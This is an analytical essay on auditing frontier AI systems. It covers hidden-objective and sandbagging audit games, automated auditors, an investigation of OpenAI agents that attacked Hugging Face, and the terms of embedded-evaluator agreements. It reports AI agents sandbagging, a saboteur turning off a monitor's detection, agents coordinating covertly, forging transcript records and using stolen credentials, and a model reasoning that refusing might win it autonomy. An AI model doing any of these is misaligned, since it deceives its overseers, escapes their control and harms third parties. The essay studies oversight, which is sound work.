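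Even the last method would have produced some false alarms, because training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab's score on the science test rose by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, without first trying to find out whether it is sandbagging. In the longer term, they want researchers to check that the method still works on models that resist it, and to develop better probes as a second line of defence.

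The advice suits an evaluator who needs to accurately measure a skill such as hacking, but it helps less with a decision about oversight. A body deciding whether to stop requiring an engineer's sign-off would want to know whether the model had been hiding its abilities, since that would be a strong reason to keep the requirement. The method also needs a correct solution to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

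### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can't play the same game twice because they learn the answer. Researchers have therefore started to give the auditor's job to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent found the objective in the Marks game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The developers had used the Marks game while building this agent, so these results may overstate its ability. A second agent, built to hold hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to go through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

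Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison much larger. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

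With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internal workings generally did worse than this tool. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have.

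How the researchers trained the flaw affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from written descriptions of their behaviour. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had been trained more strongly not to confess, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor would not know which group a commercial model most resembled.

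All of these figures come from lenient scoring, which allowed the agent ten guesses. A real auditor who made ten accusations, perhaps nine of them false, would be of little use to an approving authority. Every model in *AuditBench* also had a planted flaw, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. A stronger investigator might do better, though, since the agent often failed to use what it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the plain-text tool, the agent never tried it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that what automated auditors draw out of a model can depend on the context they are given.

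A person working with an agent has produced the best result so far. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor asked one saboteur to fix a crashing safety monitor, and the saboteur stopped the crashes by turning off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly within two hours.

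The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when condensing about 2,100 transcripts into a report. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An auditing body that received only the summary would have missed it.

This game was much easier than the sandbagging game because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Guessing would get all five answers right only once in 32 attempts, so the method works on models like these. But catching three saboteurs out of three doesn't establish a low miss rate, because the 95% upper bound from the formula for rare failures is 63%.

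### What deeper access adds

The debate over how much access auditors need began before there were many experiments to cite. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors cannot audit an AI system rigorously if they can only send queries and read the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated query access as the necessary minimum and left open when an auditor needs more. It argued that one advantage of query access is that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice.

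Cedar is a problem for that last argument, because its transcripts accurately recorded how it behaved on the tests and still misled the blue team about what it could do. The API team's failure in the Marks game also supports Casper and colleagues. But the later experiments suggest that "deeper access" is too broad a category. The blue team in the sandbagging game had every model's weights from the start and still got four out of five verdicts wrong. Permission to train the models helped more. In the Marks game, Anthropic found that its agent depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. None of the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench* included such a search.

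The best tools in *AuditBench* never looked inside the model, but they did need control over the raw text that goes into it, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. So an access agreement should probably list what auditors may do, including searching the training data, retraining a copy and controlling the raw input. A promise of "white-box access", meaning access to a model's internals, could leave out the most useful of these. Introspection adapters, a newer technique that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, would need the same permissions. They train a model to report behaviours that it picked up in fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples).

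### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a natural flaw might be more spread out. In the Marks game, the training data contained documents describing the biases. If a model picked up a similar objective during ordinary training, its data would contain no such documents, so searching the data would probably reveal less.

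Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In the sandbagging game, the red team wanted to beat the auditors and trained the underperformance in directly, so the models could underperform without reasoning about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues think this is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to a flaw that arises by accident. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist the retraining that worked on Cedar.

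The players' expectations matter too. The teams in the Marks game had reason to suspect a hidden objective, so it was clear that the API team had failed when it didn't find one. In a commercial audit, the same team would have reported that it found no hidden objective, and its client could have used the report to argue for less oversight. Suspicion had the opposite effect in the sandbagging game, where it helped lead the players to judge that Yew was sandbagging.

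Finally, the audited models were weaker than those now in use. The sandbaggers and the main *AuditBench* models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which came out in 2024, and the saboteurs were built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may be better at hiding a flaw and, as the evidence on evaluation awareness suggests, at noticing an audit. One of the saboteurs already showed a hint of this when, faced with an unauthorised request, it reasoned privately that refusing, if this was a test, "might build trust and give me more autonomy later". The researchers had trained it to sabotage, so this reasoning did not arise entirely on its own. Auditing agents will improve as well, but no experiment yet shows whether they will improve more than models' ability to hide flaws.

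The detection rates still allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should lower suspicion of a model. Suppose again that 10% of a group of models are untrustworthy, and that trustworthy models always pass. If an auditor catches 58% of the bad ones, the success rate of the best *AuditBench* tool, the probability that a model which passes is untrustworthy falls from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 22% rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 8%. With the blue team's second-phase record (one of two sandbaggers caught, and false alarms on two of three benign models), the probability would rise to 14%. Five models are far too few to take that figure literally, but it shows why an auditor's false-alarm rate matters even to someone who only worries about wrong approvals: false alarms remove trustworthy models from the group that passes.

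An accreditation body could use audit games to measure an auditor's miss rate and false alarm rate before letting it approve reduced oversight. Marks told VentureBeat that a model's developer might one day give the model to people with a proven record of finding hidden goals, and take some assurance if they found none. By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor would need to find the flaw in 30 models in a row to establish a miss rate below 10%. That would take 960 person-hours at the 32 per model that the blue team had in its first phase, not counting time on the clean models needed to measure false alarms. The examiners would also need new models each time, because anyone can practise on the published ones, including all 56 in *AuditBench*.

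## The Hugging Face investigation and the evaluators' resources

In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined a real failure at OpenAI. Unlike an audit game, which comes with a handful of models and an answer key, the investigation had no answer key and far more evidence than three people could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the AI agents had done and how far anyone should trust the investigators' findings.

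### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. Roughly 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

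The agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none went through with it.

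An auditor should probably worry most that agents forged parts of some transcripts. They developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such forgeries. The forgeries the team found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated reasons concerned the scorer, not people. But the team could not rule out subtler forgeries, which would be harder to find. Logs of internal use can make up for unreliable tests only if the agents can't alter the logs.

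### Six days on site

OpenAI invited the team for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for six days in total. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the three could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they stayed until 10 each night. If they worked twelve-hour days, they had 216 person-hours, or ten minutes per transcript. The blue team in the sandbagging game had slightly more time for five models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

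The findings changed with each visit. On the first, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then some 200 more, and the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. In the draft written afterwards, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions. The second visit mostly added time, which the team used to reconstruct files and timings and to begin matching messages to the agents that wrote them. On the third, the team received about 1,200 transcripts, some of which it already had. It was only on this visit, after the two days originally planned, that the investigators learned that agents had successfully forged parts of the record. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

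A check on whether the evidence was complete led to the third visit. During the second, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the agents behind only three of these in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled the larger set of transcripts, and this time the team could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in it. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is about 4.7%. The set still lacked some activity by the agents it included, so Wijk and colleagues put its overall coverage at a bit over 90%.

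OpenAI decided what the check could cover. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that this later break-in probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was. METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged in the proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

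OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private report. The investigators stood by their conclusions but admitted that, in some judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again.

### AI agents as analysts

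The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, for most of the reading. Among other tasks, it searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed the team to process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, AI agents could process 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in a little over three minutes.

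The analysis agents often misread the transcripts. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was credulity, because the analysts tended to adopt the reasoning of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The search for forged commands even missed those of the agent that had founded the message board.

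The team noticed no lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but was not confident it would have caught any. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysts this time, but thinks this will probably change. Using a model from another developer might have reduced the risk of collusion, but would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential logs to a competitor.

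The team ran out of time to read the output well before it ran out of computing power. The analysts produced more than a thousand pages, and on the last visit the team had no time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches, including the one for agents evading security checks. The game with planted saboteurs had only five models, so a person had time to find the evidence that the AI auditor's summary had left out.

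AI tools clearly let auditors do much more. Wijk and colleagues call a similar investigation without them "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and several kinds of consistent evidence support the main account. The tools provide much weaker support for claims that something did not happen. When a credulous analyst finds no serious attempt to deceive people, there may have been none, or the analyst may have accepted an agent's excuse. A body that approves reduced oversight would depend heavily on negative findings like this one.

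### Who pays for the computing

The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR's advertised salaries reached $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Even at that salary, three people's pay for six days would come to about $36,000. So although METR took no payment for the investigation, OpenAI, the company being audited, covered the largest expense of the on-site work.

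In *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) objects that the team worked on OpenAI's premises, with data OpenAI had assembled and credits it had donated. Other donors could remove at least the last objection by paying for the credits. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving in July 2026. That amount would have paid for the investigation's credits with $200,000 left over.

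The team needed OpenAI's help as well as money. OpenAI raised the team's processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. It also switched off safety filters that had interfered with analysing transcripts about hacking, a step the team called crucial. An independent body would need a right to this kind of help and the budget to pay for it.

### Pay, skills and inside knowledge

METR's finances have improved quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its largest earlier support included a share of the $38 million that RAND (2024) announced for a joint project with METR. Even so, METR was a small tenant in a shared office when a reporter visited for The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The figures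 for OpenAI in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* are much larger than METR's.

| Organisation | Staff or money | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 30 staff | April 2026 | The Indian Express |
| METR | About 35 staff | 2026 | Business Standard |
| METR | About $71 million committed in six months | August 2026 | METR |
| METR and RAND together | About $38 million | October 2024 | RAND |
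| OpenAI | $122 billion funding round | March 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| OpenAI | $14 billion projected loss | For the year 2026 | IBTimes UK |

A loss of $14 billion a year is about $38 million a day, so the money METR raised in six months would cover less than two days of losses.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, nevertheless said that its problem was finding people, not money. Advertised salaries partly support this. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher, while METR, by Ottenheimer's account, offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in digital forensics. The jobs differ, and shares in OpenAI, which is preparing to go public, may be worth more than the difference in salary. Barnes has also written, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies has risen so fast.

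In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026), Hashim described economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, and suggested that the chance to see the work from inside may tempt them more than the pay. This makes the evaluators' staff shortage hard to fix with donations. The people best able to question a developer's claims are also the ones who would gain most from working there, and when one of them leaves to do so, the evaluators lose an employee and there is one fewer outside critic. Large firms entering the field, such as Accenture, can pay more than a nonprofit but must recruit many of the same specialists.

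Evaluators can't get all the knowledge they need by hiring experts. The Hugging Face team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had built its datasets. The agents wrote in a private jargon that the investigators learned only by reading it for days. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so nobody on the team could question it or rerun its tasks. Another three weeks in the office would have helped the team understand the jargon but wouldn't have given it access to the model.

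Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models in March, and says others later probed its public systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. Ottenheimer puts the loss from the stolen key at about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, more than the whole Hugging Face investigation used. An organisation of 35 people that holds several developers' secrets needs security nearly as strong as theirs, and has to pay for it from a much smaller budget.

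### How much a small team can check

An auditor can check a company's claims without rebuilding its work. Three people could handle the sample of 100 random messages, and it revealed that most of the activity related to the attack was missing from their transcripts. The outsiders' finished report also went into more depth than OpenAI's 38-page account, which covered two months of events. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's account mostly confirmed what was already known, while the outsiders' report revealed far more.

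Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, also found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They each spent three weeks there in July and August, with access to internal code and documentation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they discovered several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A single METR employee had obtained similar results at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks.

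These are good results for such small teams, but finding flaws is the easier part of an approving authority's job. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. An authority would have to check them, look for any flaws they had introduced, and decide whether three weeks without a new discovery meant that the monitor was sound or that the reviewers had run out of ideas.

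Evaluators may lack access more than they lack people, but the evidence is mixed. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that it could not settle the question of hidden misbehaviour without deep access to OpenAI's systems. In October, as Mother Jones notes, METR wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The Hugging Face team also learned a great deal when OpenAI gave it more transcripts, but it had already learned a great deal on its second visit by spending more time with largely the same material. By the third visit, it had more results than it could read. Barnes has called hiring the central constraint on METR's work.

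Better access probably makes the shortage of people worse, because evaluators need staff to use it. METR lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, and six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic. If all six come from the technical staff, placing six more at each of OpenAI, Google and Meta would leave one person for everything else.

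## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before METR's staff had desks and laptops at Anthropic, they reviewed the company's risk reports on its own models and published their opinion of the reports' reasoning.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though not negligible. It examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It also relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

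To check this, METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and samples of Anthropic's test data. It also interviewed key employees, listed the assumptions its own assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR's main reservation was that Opus 4 might do some of its misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

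In one of its smaller disagreements with METR, Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give an unreliable model less work and fewer chances to do damage. METR answered that such a model might do so anyway to mislead researchers about the trend in AI abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the others before publication. This made the report's argument sounder, but it also meant that METR had helped to strengthen the case it was judging. An approving authority that helped its applicants in this way would need to avoid approving its own suggestions.

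METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between commercial and public interests, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and justified. The only redacted details that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing went into Opus 4 than its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

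Later reviews were less favorable. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to review the report again if changes in the final public text affected its opinion. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research. METR doubted the staff survey because of the sample size and the framing and coarseness of the questions. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported that something like this was happening.

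### The four-company assessment

METR chose the question for the *Frontier Risk Report* itself, whereas in a review of a company's report, the company has already chosen it. METR asked whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI.

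METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could leave the exercise without explanation at any time before approving the use of that information.

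Because companies could leave silently, the report provides much less assurance. Under these terms, if six companies had joined and the two with the worst monitoring had dropped out, METR would have published a report on the remaining four, and readers would not have known that any had left. Nothing suggests that this happened.

METR was unusually frank about the other compromises. It depends on good relations with the companies, so it disputed relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between participants. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. METR stood by its conclusions and stated that the report left out nothing important to them without saying so. These choices seem reasonable for an organisation that wants the companies to take part again. They would be much harder to defend in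 a body whose approval the companies needed, since that body would not depend on being invited.

### Promises in September, negotiations in October

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading companies and singled out METR as suitable, Scripps News reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to follow Anthropic in expanding outsiders' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

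Both companies also made promises about publication. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. The White House pledge on outside evaluators, a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed at the end of the month. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Donald Trump, who also signed it, has called it "morally binding". The signatories did not settle how to conduct the evaluations, so a company could claim to have kept its word after a very brief and narrow evaluation.

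The private talks went less smoothly than the public statements suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction would be expensive for a small nonprofit because so few qualified people are available.

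Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

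More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, pointed to a pressure that no contract clause would remove: without common standards, the companies control the access evaluators depend on, and evaluators know they could lose it.

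### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
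- The third tier adds access close to an employee's. METR is the only member so far.

Anthropic pays Accenture's Faculty for work that includes adversarial testing and assessing whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, the two had yet to agree on what Faculty could see and how it would report. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. Faculty therefore has less freedom to publish, for now, than METR, which takes no money from Anthropic.

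OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. As thezvi reports, each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could subvert their developers unnoticed.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
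- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the easiest to compare:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six staff | Six people for four months |
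| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting their developers |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and test results |
| Publication | Own assessments, with no company veto | Two reports, including questions that Apollo could not assess |
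| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | Can question redactions publicly without revealing the content | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |

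Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the same three categories as information Anthropic can redact.

The last row of the table could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs show it. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's formal attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI if an employee says something mistaken in casual conversation. But a failure that left no record may never become public, even though auditors need people's recollections most for such failures.

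thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and thought their investigations valuable, but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, which he understood as a promise of employee-level access. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, according to what each assessment needs. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI has called this a first phase, which leaves room for wider access later, and thezvi hopes that it will serve as a bridge to what Altman promised. He also thinks that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Former OpenAI safety researchers, he reports, found the conditions unacceptable.

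In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He says the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both reactions are fair. In the Hugging Face investigation, a few people found a lot but left much of the output unread.

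### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. Between the September promises and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

Korbak's account appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property,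 which he denied. In a joint letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outsiders and warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three AI safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed with the letter that the ability to monitor models should be preserved, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

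Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the episode to cut its ties with METR. It has not done so, and METR was one of the four assessors in November. The fear among staff could still do harm even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the simplest precaution is to say less. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would help, but employees would still have to trust that the interviews stayed private.

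### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

The most important result so far came from a separate project. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and to what extent AI was responsible. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began well before the embedded arrangement and is not part of it.

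*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes METR's report at length. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code written. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld relevant information in only a few cases.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

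This result depended on access to unreleased models. The data included three, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds.

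METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, but it was very uncertain about that number. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

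METR acknowledged weaknesses in the measurement. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. If a more typical rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

In August, Anthropic had appeared to reach a different conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe that it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's "twice" and Anthropic's "not yet twice" look contradictory, but they are ratios with different denominators:

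METR's ratio = current pace ÷ pace from March 2024 to October 2025

Anthropic's ratio = current pace ÷ current pace if nobody used AI

With the earlier pace set at 1, the current pace is 2. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, because the other 20% would have happened anyway. Anthropic's ratio would then be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, so METR and Anthropic could both be right.

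The calculation treats research speed and benchmark progress as the same thing, which is only roughly true. It also assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period. If AI had already been raising the pace by a quarter then, Anthropic's ratio would be exactly 2. Whether AI has doubled the speed of research therefore depends partly on how useful AI was in 2024 and 2025, which a benchmark can't measure.

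The dates also differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covered events up to 15 July, while METR's estimate is for October. Anthropic's later figures were closer to METR's. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its figure was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

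Some disagreement remains. METR compared the public version of the August report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After comparing her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing growing risks, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If that threshold uses the same comparison as the August statement, METR's central estimates don't quite establish that Anthropic has crossed it.

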